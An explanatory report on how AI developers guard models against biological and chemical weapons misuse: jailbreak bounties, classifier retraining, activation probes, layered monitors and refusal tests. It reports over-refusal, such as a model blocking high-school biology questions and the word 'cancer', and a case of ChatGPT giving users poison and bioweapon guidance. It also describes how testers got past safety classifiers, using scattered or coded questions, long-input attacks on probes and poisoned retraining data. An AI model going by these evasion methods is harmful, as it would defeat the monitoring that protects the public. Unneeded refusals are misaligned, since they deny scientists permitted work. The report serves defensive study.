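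How much a delay matters depends on how long the harm takes to cause. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to build a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. In 2025, it predicted that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available on at most 10–20% of days. On that estimate, someone working for 90 days could have access to one on at most 9 to 18 of them. As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak since it introduced the classifiers in May 2025.

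But a repair would come too late if someone could get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. Anthropic thinks this is less likely but says it can't be confident. Peng and colleagues also caution against relying on rapid response alone when one harmful answer could cause substantial damage.

Anthropic's repair of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a real example of responding to one reported technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone while the US export controls were in force. This prevented anyone from exploiting the weakness during the repair, but all legitimate users also lost access.

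Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, whereas Peng and colleagues kept refusals at their previous level. The classifier blocked the reported technique over 99% of the time. That result is comparable to Peng and colleagues' test of their defense on attacks it had already seen, not to their harder test on unseen variants.

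### Paying people to find jailbreaks

A developer can also pay outsiders to report jailbreaks through a bug bounty, which provides examples before a malicious user supplies them. In 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000, with larger rewards for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and produced better answers. It calculated that the top reward would pay $520 an hour if a skilled person took 50 hours to find a good jailbreak.

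By February 2026, Anthropic had raised the maximum to $45,000, and over 100 people were taking part in an average month. Approved participants get free access to a model and try to make it answer eight harmful biology questions. Anthropic can monitor their attempts and train on them, so it does not have to pick these attacks out of ordinary traffic.

The bounty matters more because Anthropic had meanwhile reduced its use of offline monitoring for biological and chemical weapons misuse, which it said it had not found "actionable enough to prioritize". Rapid response needs examples of jailbreaks, and these come only from reports or monitoring. Later in the year, Anthropic still listed offline monitoring among its cyber safeguards for Fable 5.

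OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to look for a single jailbreak that would make ChatGPT agent answer ten biology and chemistry questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) moved from occasional biology bounties to an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes testing the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. In one set of tests, half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. That half serves a similar purpose to Peng and colleagues' unseen variants. These tests measure how well the model itself resists jailbreaks, without the classifiers used alongside it in deployment.

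Government testers also provide examples of attacks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes work with the American and British government bodies that test AI models. The testers used an automated system to refine a weak jailbreak into one that was effective across many requests, and Anthropic used the result to improve its safeguards. Attackers could automate the same process, so they could also produce variants quickly.

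A bounty uncovers only the jailbreaks that people are willing to report. Someone planning an attack has no reason to take part, and others may earn more by selling a jailbreak privately. Anthropic therefore pays threat intelligence companies to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

### The risk of poisoned examples

Retraining a classifier on observed attacks also gives attackers some influence over it. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that tampering with about 1% of the training examples could make a retrained classifier block almost all harmless messages of a chosen type, or miss most jailbreaks. They tested a publicly available classifier, so the effect on a company's own system could be smaller or larger.

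Developers can reduce this risk by checking new examples and testing each retrained classifier on separate harmful and harmless messages before using it. These tests should reveal a broad failure but could miss damage confined to a narrow subject. Vetting bounty participants also helps, but not when the examples come from ordinary users. More thorough checks take longer, and the original jailbreak may keep working until they are finished.

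## Anthropic's classifiers that block biological and chemical weapons help in real time

The classifiers that Anthropic retrains after a jailbreak report grew out of research on universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer nearly any harmful question in a field. A person without scientific training who wanted to build a weapon would need many detailed answers and couldn't tell which were wrong. A jailbreak that worked only occasionally or gave vague answers would not help them much. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore focused on stopping universal jailbreaks and accepted that some individual questions would get through.

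### From written rules to a classifier

The method starts with a constitution, a list in plain English of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes obtaining restricted chemicals, purifying them and producing them on a larger scale. The allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines. Sharma and colleagues found the allowed list essential for limiting unnecessary refusals.

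A language model with no refusal training then writes questions, with harmful and harmless answers, for every category on both lists. Software translates and rewords these examples and adds known jailbreak techniques, so the classifier learns to recognise a subject when someone disguises it. A model also generates new attacks. Anthropic adds harmless material from outside contractors and trains language models to act as classifiers using the whole collection.

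The 2025 system had two classifiers. The input classifier read the user's message before the model replied. The output classifier read the answer as the model wrote it and, after each token, estimated how likely the full answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. Users could therefore read an answer as the model wrote it, without waiting for the classifier to check all of it.

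### Thousands of hours of attacks on a prototype

To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail that an unprotected model would give, as judged by another language model. The researchers estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. They based this partly on participants' own reports, which may be too high.

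None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard, and none answered more than five in full detail. In many of the better reports, participants exploited the grading by rewording a question until it was almost harmless, or by getting very long answers that were likely to include some of the details the grader checked for. One report's apparent complete success came from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

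The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for practical use. The researchers then built a cheaper version for chemical weapons only, with a much longer list of allowed content. They tested it on automated jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training data. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% with refusal training alone to under 5%. They raised refusals on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

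The human attackers never tried to break the system that produced these better figures. The refusal rate also depends on how much the rules cover. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader set of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. In both cases, the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so the average understates the problem for some users.

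### Why one classifier should read both question and answer

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two weaknesses in this design. An input classifier can miss a harmful question that someone has split up and scattered through a long, harmless text. An output classifier can miss a harmful answer written in coded language that makes sense only alongside the question.

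Such attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% when Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of this type to the questions. Because the drop varied so much, they thought attackers could probably find methods that reduce performance less.

The researchers' solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the question, then scores it together with the answer as the model writes the answer. Paid testers tried to get past both this design and the separate classifiers to obtain answers to eight weapons-related questions. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the eight in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 such methods in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers, and two in 226,000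 attempts against the exchange classifier.

The rate per attempt fell by more than half, but the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance. The time testers needed is further evidence of an improvement. Four methods got the older system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one method did so on the newer system, and it took 100 hours.

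### What two-stage screening saves

The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the pair it replaced, because a larger model now had to read every answer. To reduce this, Anthropic added a classifier that uses less compute to read every exchange first and pass the suspicious ones to the stronger classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, so the first classifier can be fairly inaccurate and flag far more exchanges than the system could reasonably refuse.

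If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share p of the traffic, the average cost per exchange is c₁ + p × c₂. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, and the cheap classifier costs $1 per thousand exchanges and the stronger one $3, the same ratio as in Anthropic's system.

| Arrangement | First stage | Second stage | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
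| Strong classifier reads everything | None | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Cheap classifier passes on 10% | $1,000 | $300 | $1,300 |
| Probe passes on 5.5% | Almost nothing | $165 | About $165 |

In the middle row, the first stage accounts for 77% of the compute, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues reported. Replacing it with something that needs almost no compute would therefore save far more than making the strong classifier more efficient.

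The second stage can't catch harmful exchanges that the first stage misses. If the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. Anthropic therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its internal tests.

With newer models and more efficient software, the two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Testers found high-risk vulnerabilities at almost the same rate, five in 569,000 attempts, and none of these methods got detailed enough answers to all eight questions. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort. So even when paid testers don't find a universal jailbreak, more skilled attackers might.

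### How probes work

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight it has learned and adds up the results:

z_t = w · a_t + b

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and a higher z_t means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the only extra work is this multiplication and addition. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's downloadable Gemma models, a probe on the version with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

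Anthropic changed the usual way of training a probe in two ways. It averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger a block. It also weighted each position in proportion to exp(z̄_t), where z̄_t is the averaged score, so that positions with high scores count most in training. The training labels mark a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but a harmful exchange may open with several innocent sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving those sentences low scores. With the weighting, an innocent opening has little effect on training, while a high score in a harmless exchange brings a heavy penalty.

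The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, leaving out any attacker whose work had been used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe blocked attacks almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but it flagged more harmless science questions.

Combining the probe with the text classifier worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining two text classifiers, because the scores of the probe and the text classifier were less closely correlated. Two text classifiers process the same words in much the same way, so a disguise that gets past one will often get past the other. The probe uses the internal activations of the model that is producing the answer. That model plausibly has to interpret a disguised question before it can answer, so its activations may reflect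 the question's meaning even when the words look innocent. Cunningham and colleagues measured the difference in errors but did not test this explanation.

### Results for the combined system

The final system runs a probe on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would have blocked without blocking it. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system.

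| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused | Computing cost compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

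The combined system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and one-eighth as much as the earlier two-stage system, which fits the arithmetic above. This saving is the clearest result, and the advantage in security is less certain. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but at the earlier two-stage system's rate they would have found between one and two, so the result does not show that the new system is stronger. However, finding that vulnerability took 30 hours, and no method got answers to all eight questions.

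The refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the 0.38-point increase in refusals in the 2025 paper, but most of that drop came before the probes. The combined system refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it. An average over all traffic is also a poor measure of how often the system refuses scientists. If 1% of requests concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals were among them, the system would refuse one in 20 of those requests.

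### Google's probes and very long inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the user's input. They worked fairly well on short requests, but some failed almost completely when the researchers placed a harmful request in a very long input made up mostly of ordinary computer code.

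| How the probe combines its scores | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole input | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighting of the tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Learned weighting, with long inputs in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging the probe's scores over the whole input fails because a few harmful sentences hardly change the average of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Using the highest-scoring single tokens solves this but causes more false alarms, since a long input has more tokens that could look suspicious. The researchers chose to score every run of ten tokens and keep the highest result. Adding long inputs to the training data also worked, but training then took 22 times the resources.

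Changes other than length also caused trouble. The chosen probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages and 42% of those that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model instructed to look for cyber misuse, missed 14% and 21% of the same attacks. Kramár and colleagues got a lower overall error rate than with either alone by using the probe for clear cases and Flash for the uncertain 8%, though the margins of error were wide. A combination of this kind cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash on everything.

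Google has since put probes for cyber misuse into public versions of Gemini. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Anthropic's probe is less vulnerable to the averaging problem because it scores recent tokens instead of the whole exchange. But when Cunningham and colleagues compared probe designs, they cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, a small fraction of the length that Google tested. Google also tested a simple probe that, like Anthropic's, uses a moving average. It missed 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of harmless long inputs. Anthropic trains its probe differently, so its false positive rate could be much lower, but the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues did not cover very long inputs, such as a large set of papers uploaded by a scientist.

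### Turning a gap into a block

Rapid response adds a newly discovered type of jailbreak to the training data. If the classifier allows a whole subject it should block, the developer can correct this by changing the written rules in the constitution.

Suppose reviewers notice that a classifier blocks questions about making a restricted chemical but allows questions about getting the specialised equipment needed to make it. The developer adds this equipment to the blocked list. It also adds related harmless subjects, such as choosing glassware for a school laboratory, to the allowed list, because otherwise the classifier might start blocking every question about laboratory equipment. A language model writes new examples for both lists, software produces translated and disguised versions, and the developer retrains the classifier.

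The developer then has to choose a new threshold. For their chemical weapons classifiers, Sharma and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept the ones that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. Under one limit, the refusal rate on harmless multi-message conversations could rise by at most half a percentage point. Another capped false alarms on harmless requests designed to look suspicious. The developer can also test the new classifier on past attacks to check that closing one gap has not opened another. It can then run the classifier in shadow deployment before letting it block anyone.

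The same steps can be used to make a classifier block less. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting its biology constitution to allow more harmless uses, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. Deciding which biology to count as harmless took much longer than repairing a known jailbreak, which can take days. Anthropic then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research.

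### What broad blocking costs biologists and chemists

When Anthropic first used these classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it wanted to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The narrow rules let through a good deal of dual-use research by design. With Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, the company deliberately blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a weaker model.

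Anthropic explained that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biology tasks and could significantly help a malicious user. It was also worried about sophisticated attackers, including state weapons programmes, who know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Dangerous and ordinary research can be very similar. The blood pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed everyone's access to the model by weeks or months.

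The launch classifier blocked much more than dual-use research. A tester publishing as seconds0 gave Fable 5 a set of 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology and 11 of the 15 in virology. They blocked none in high-school mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Because the classifier blocked every high-school biology question in the sample, it was plainly not separating weapons work from teaching. The overall block rate of 36% reflects the tester's choice of subjects and is a poor guide to ordinary use. With only 15 questions per subject, the difference between high-school biology and virology is also uncertain.

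Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that Fable 5 treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reported that Anthropic said it was working to reduce false positives for biological research.

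Mowshowitz defended the decision by arguing that users lost little when the system occasionally switched to the weaker model, because they would otherwise have had only that model. This is a good argument for someone who asks about biology now and then, but it is much less convincing for a biologist, who would get the weaker model for most of the working day and gain almost nothing from the release.

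The August update, which cut biology blocks by about 85%, mainly helped with everyday and clinical questions, such as interpreting laboratory results or understanding symptoms. The figure covers all blocks, so it does not show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. Toxicology and molecular design are routine work for many medicinal chemists as well as biologists.

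The same limits apply to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so material the scientist never typed can trigger a block. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user changes it back. Anthropic charges for biology requests it blocks before any answer appears, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. A researcher whose request is wrongly blocked still pays, though Anthropic says biology is among the categories with the fewest false positives.

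Anthropic accommodates professionals mainly through trusted access. In 2025, it manually vetted organisations that wanted an exemption from the classifiers, checking their legitimacy, information security and compliance with its policies. It now runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers approved professionals versions of its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models that allow more biology work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can apply through this programme to use the company's most capable model for biology research.

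Verification suits the problem better than adjusting the threshold further, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can ask the same question, and the text alone may not show who is asking. But verification excludes some legitimate users. Anthropic says access to Mythos 5.2 is for vetted organisations, so students and independent researchers could find it harder to qualify. Using the model also requires 30 days of data retention by default, which is a problem for drug companies with confidential research. Anthropic is developing a system that would monitor conversations stored on the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, it lets some cybersecurity customers keep their existing zero data retention terms, but it has announced no such exception for life scientists.

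## OpenAI's layered safeguards for biology and chemistry

OpenAI also stops dangerous answers in real time, but its plan does not depend on stopping every one. The company expects that someone building a biological or chemical weapon would need repeated help with their own failed experiments, so frequent refusals or a ban should slow them down. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI is therefore less concerned about a single answer that gets past one safeguard. Greenblatt made the same assumption in his proposal, but treated real-time refusals as optional.

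### From the 2025 plan to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) set out the plan. The company expected its next models to reach "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. A model at this level could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI had already tried early versions of the safeguards on less capable models, such as o3, and used that experience to fix problems in its human review process.

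In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own virtual computer. It was the first product the company treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In July 2026, it gave the same rating to all three sizes of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), the first time smaller models in a family had received it. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is also rated High.

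The rating is based partly on four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning level on three of them when the company counted refusals as correct answers. On virology troubleshooting, it scored 63.1% by this method, compared with a warning level of 31% based on the scores of strong human experts. OpenAI thinks two of the three tests may have become too easy to be informative, and says laboratory trials could still change its conclusion.

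The next level, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human help. Astra scored below the warning level on all four tests for this. OpenAI acknowledges that these levels are hard to set, and based several of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

### What the model refuses

OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests that are plainly about weapons. For dual-use subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, OpenAI planned in 2025 to give the general public high-level explanations without step-by-step instructions or help with failed experiments. Such an answer could still teach an expert something but would be hard for a novice to act on.

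OpenAI tests this training on synthetic prompts, red-team prompts and prompts from real use. It runs the model without its monitors, so the scores measure only the model's own behaviour.

| Type of biology prompt | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk: answered safely | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use: answered safely | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
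| Harmless: not refused unnecessarily | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.4 unnecessarily refused about 30% of the harmless prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never did, but it gave slightly more unsafe answers than GPT-5.4. Astra did much better on the dangerous prompts and only about one percentage point worse on the harmless ones. This suggests that better training can improve safety without a large increase in unnecessary refusals, at least on OpenAI's own prompts.

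### A topic monitor followed by a reasoning monitor

Two monitors check conversations while the model is in use. The first, a fast classifier, flags messages about either cybersecurity or biology and chemistry, the two areas where OpenAI applies its strictest safeguards. It passes these messages to the second, a language model trained to reason about safety rules. The second monitor determines which category of threat, if any, an answer falls into and blocks answers in high-risk categories.

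For example, a student who asks how cells copy their DNA might trigger the first monitor, because the subject is biology. The second monitor should classify the question as harmless and let the answer through. If someone asks for help with a failed experiment on a respiratory virus, the second monitor may block the answer, even though many legitimate researchers need the same help.

OpenAI added probes to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. If a probe detects signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that a request that gets past one is less likely to get past the other.

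### What the 94.8% detection rate measures

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the complete monitoring system detected 94.8% of the harmful biology examples in its test set. It detected 87.7% when judging prompts and 89.7% when judging the model's answers. If the overall figure counts an example as caught when either check flags it, 5.2% of examples got past both checks. Only about 1.3% would have done so if the checks' errors were independent, so the two checks probably tend to miss the same examples.

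The test set combined borderline and plausibly high-risk conversations from real use, conversations found by OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples of misuse that OpenAI had not seen in practice. Specialists checked the examples. Because OpenAI chose difficult cases, the system might detect a larger share of obvious requests than it did of the test set. But the real conversations came from misuse that OpenAI had already noticed or suspected, so the detection rate could overstate how well the system catches methods that nobody has found.

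OpenAI's table has no false positive rate to go with the detection rate, so it can't show how many scientists the system interrupts.

In a separate test, red-team members attempted six tasks related to entirely new biological threats, and the safeguards detected 93.5% of their key prompts. OpenAI called this an early result, but it is useful because the prompts came from people actively trying to complete the tasks.

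The same monitor design covers cybersecurity, where it detected 80.6% of the harmful examples. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers could read the second monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, which real attackers can't do. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Neither these results nor a detection rate on a fixed set of examples measures how easily someone could get past the biology safeguards.

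### What happens to an account after a block

Under the 2025 plan, a blocked answer triggers an automated review, followed by a human review when needed. OpenAI may then suspend the account, investigate the user further and, in egregious cases, notify the police.

By 2026 OpenAI had more options short of a ban. It can monitor an account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to advanced biology or invite the user to apply for trusted access. It also acts on dual-use requests, which don't necessarily break its rules, when it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation. A researcher who repeatedly asks about a sensitive subject could therefore face restrictions even if they never ask for help with a weapon.

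According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This lets OpenAI respond to weak evidence without cutting off the user's access. A legitimate scientist flagged by mistake would still be hindered, but could continue to use the model for other work.

Account measures are harder to apply when another company builds a product on OpenAI's models. Thousands of students might use a tutoring app through a single business account, and suspending that account because of one student would cut off all the others. OpenAI lets business customers attach an optional identifier to each user's requests so that OpenAI can restrict only the person responsible. OpenAI describes account enforcement in general as "a coarse tool" for dual-use subjects.

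OpenAI keeps the details of its safeguards in an internal report because attackers could use some of them. This is sensible, but it makes the account measures the hardest layer for outsiders to assess. Outsiders can see refusals and the detection rate OpenAI publishes, but they can't tell from these how many flags lead to a suspension or how long the review takes.

### Trusted access for vetted scientists

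In its 2025 plan, OpenAI also promised vetted institutions more helpful models for work such as developing diagnostics and treatments. This became a programme called Life Science Special Access, which OpenAI has since developed into Trusted Access for Biology Research. Under the current programme, approved organisations can get higher-risk dual-use answers from OpenAI's main models. GPT-Rosalind is a separate life-sciences model.

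OpenAI checks the institution and its intended use before granting access. It still monitors approved users and blocks some of their requests. A vaccine laboratory might get help with a virus experiment that the ordinary service would refuse, but it could not get help with a weapon.

The biology programme is for organisations, while individuals can apply to OpenAI's equivalent programme for cybersecurity. Starting with organisations makes sense because they can vouch for their staff and supervise their work. But this restriction leaves independent researchers with the restricted service, as Anthropic's rules for Mythos 5.2 do.

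OpenAI has measured the effect of this kind of access in cybersecurity. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a program to prove that a software flaw was exploitable when it had ordinary safeguards, and 92% when it had the access settings for approved defenders. The biology programme's effect may be smaller or larger, but the result shows how much useful ability a developer can withhold from the public while still offering it to selected users.

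This makes vetting important. But OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes insiders, who might pass any check on their employer, so monitoring after approval matters at least as much as the approval itself.

### How OpenAI handles chemical weapons

OpenAI gives biological and chemical risk a single rating and uses the same monitors for both. They restrict some answers to vetted users, including help improving methods for growing or modifying toxins and scaling up restricted processes.

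The tests behind the rating are almost entirely about biology. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it prioritises biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category. The four tests for the High level cover virology and biology lab work, and the current tests for the Critical level cover proteins, viruses and evolution. The published refusal scores and detection rates are also labelled as biology.

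This makes little practical difference at the High level, because a High rating brings in safeguards for both biology and chemistry. It could matter more at the Critical level. A model might become able to help an expert design a new chemical weapon before it could help one design a new virus, and tests on proteins and viruses would be unlikely to reveal that ability. Red teams and outside testers, whose findings OpenAI also considers, could still notice it.

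Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds also cover chemical and biological weapons together. But Anthropic has published some results for chemistry alone, because the improved version of its 2025 classifiers dealt only with chemical weapons. Those results measure how well the classifiers block requests, not how much a model could help someone make a chemical weapon.

### An outside test of refusals

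SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before and after its limited release in June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes two kinds of test that measure different things.

The first measured what the model could do without OpenAI's biology filters, which the company had also switched off when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April. Sol scored higher than any human expert on each of four knowledge tests. It occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its answers. Testing without filters helps a developer decide how strong its safeguards need to be, but it can't show how well the filters work.

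The second test, BioTIER, measured refusals. It uses harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts, and a model does well if it refuses the high-risk ones and answers the harmless ones. Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and correctly answered 99% of the harmless ones. SecureBio says the best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts, with both their own refusals and filters around them.

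OpenAI's own test found that Sol answered 94.3% of severe-risk prompts safely, much higher than its 66% on SecureBio's BioTIER. The two tests used different prompts and scoring criteria. OpenAI counts an answer as safe if it follows the company's policy, which can allow a general explanation. BioTIER counts only outright blocks and answers that don't substantively address the question. A useful but general answer could therefore pass OpenAI's test and fail SecureBio's. SecureBio has also noted that the answers Sol did give varied considerably in risk, so its result doesn't show that a third of the prompts produced dangerous instructions.

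SecureBio's summary does not state whether OpenAI's filters were on during the refusal test, and this could make a large difference. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% after Google added blocks outside the model, with no drop in the share of harmless prompts that Gemini answered. The 66% result is more worrying if OpenAI's filters were on, because it would then describe the combined protection rather than Sol's training alone.

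SecureBio later tested Astra in a configuration with safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the prompts it was supposed to refuse and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. Compared with Sol, it answered about half as many high-risk prompts but refused almost five times as many harmless ones. In its own tests, OpenAI also found an improvement on dangerous prompts and a small increase in unnecessary refusals.

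### What a refusal test misses

A test like BioTIER scores each prompt separately, so it doesn't measure anything the developer does to an account over time. If a model refused 66% of high-risk requests and each attempt were independent, someone who asked the same question in three different ways would have about a 71% chance of getting at least one answer. Someone who asked 100 different high-risk questions once each would get about 34 answers.

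If the developer suspended every account after its fifth refusal, the same person would get only two or three answers on average before losing access. Both services would have a refusal rate of 66%, but the one that suspends accounts would be far harder to misuse. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has not published a rule like this, so the numbers only illustrate how much a refusal test can leave out.

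Outside testers have difficulty measuring this layer. They could lose their accounts before finishing if the developer enforced its usual bans, but if it exempted them, they would never see when it would have acted. A tester whose account was closed might also not know whether a classifier, a human reviewer or some unrelated signal had caused it. Clymer and colleagues' method of telling red-team members when they would have been banned offers a way around this, but it requires the developer's cooperation.

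A detection rate can include flags raised after the user already has the answer. To judge the whole system, an outsider would therefore need to know how many harmful answers people received before OpenAI acted, as well as the refusal and detection rates.

### Hundreds of hazardous questions to ChatGPT

These measures gave different results in a case The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026, in which hundreds of ChatGPT users around the world asked how to make poisons and biological weapons, and some received detailed answers. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates the investigation to 25 July and says such questions had surged after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT the previous summer.

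The Journal's sources included policy advisers, bioweapons researchers, and current and former employees of OpenAI and other leading AI companies. Pearl (2026) noted in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that the investigation did not fully explain how OpenAI had detected the users, but strongly implied that they were real users, not testers. Scientists and defence experts later checked some of the answers for accuracy.

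According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees said high-school biology students could follow. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because this would hinder health researchers. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of the incidents to the authorities, and was not legally required to.

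OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons. According to a Russian-language account, *ChatGPT и создание биологического оружия*, OpenAI also said that it trains its models to reject harmful requests, evaluates the safety of each new version in several stages, and can pass users' details to the police when there is a real danger.

The suspensions show that OpenAI detected these users, at least eventually. For those who received usable instructions, the refusals and real-time blocks had already failed, and a suspension could only prevent further help through that account.

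The number of suspensions is also little help to outsiders in estimating how many people OpenAI missed. If the company had suspended 300 people, it would have missed about 16 if its system detected 95% of such users, and another 300 if it detected only half.

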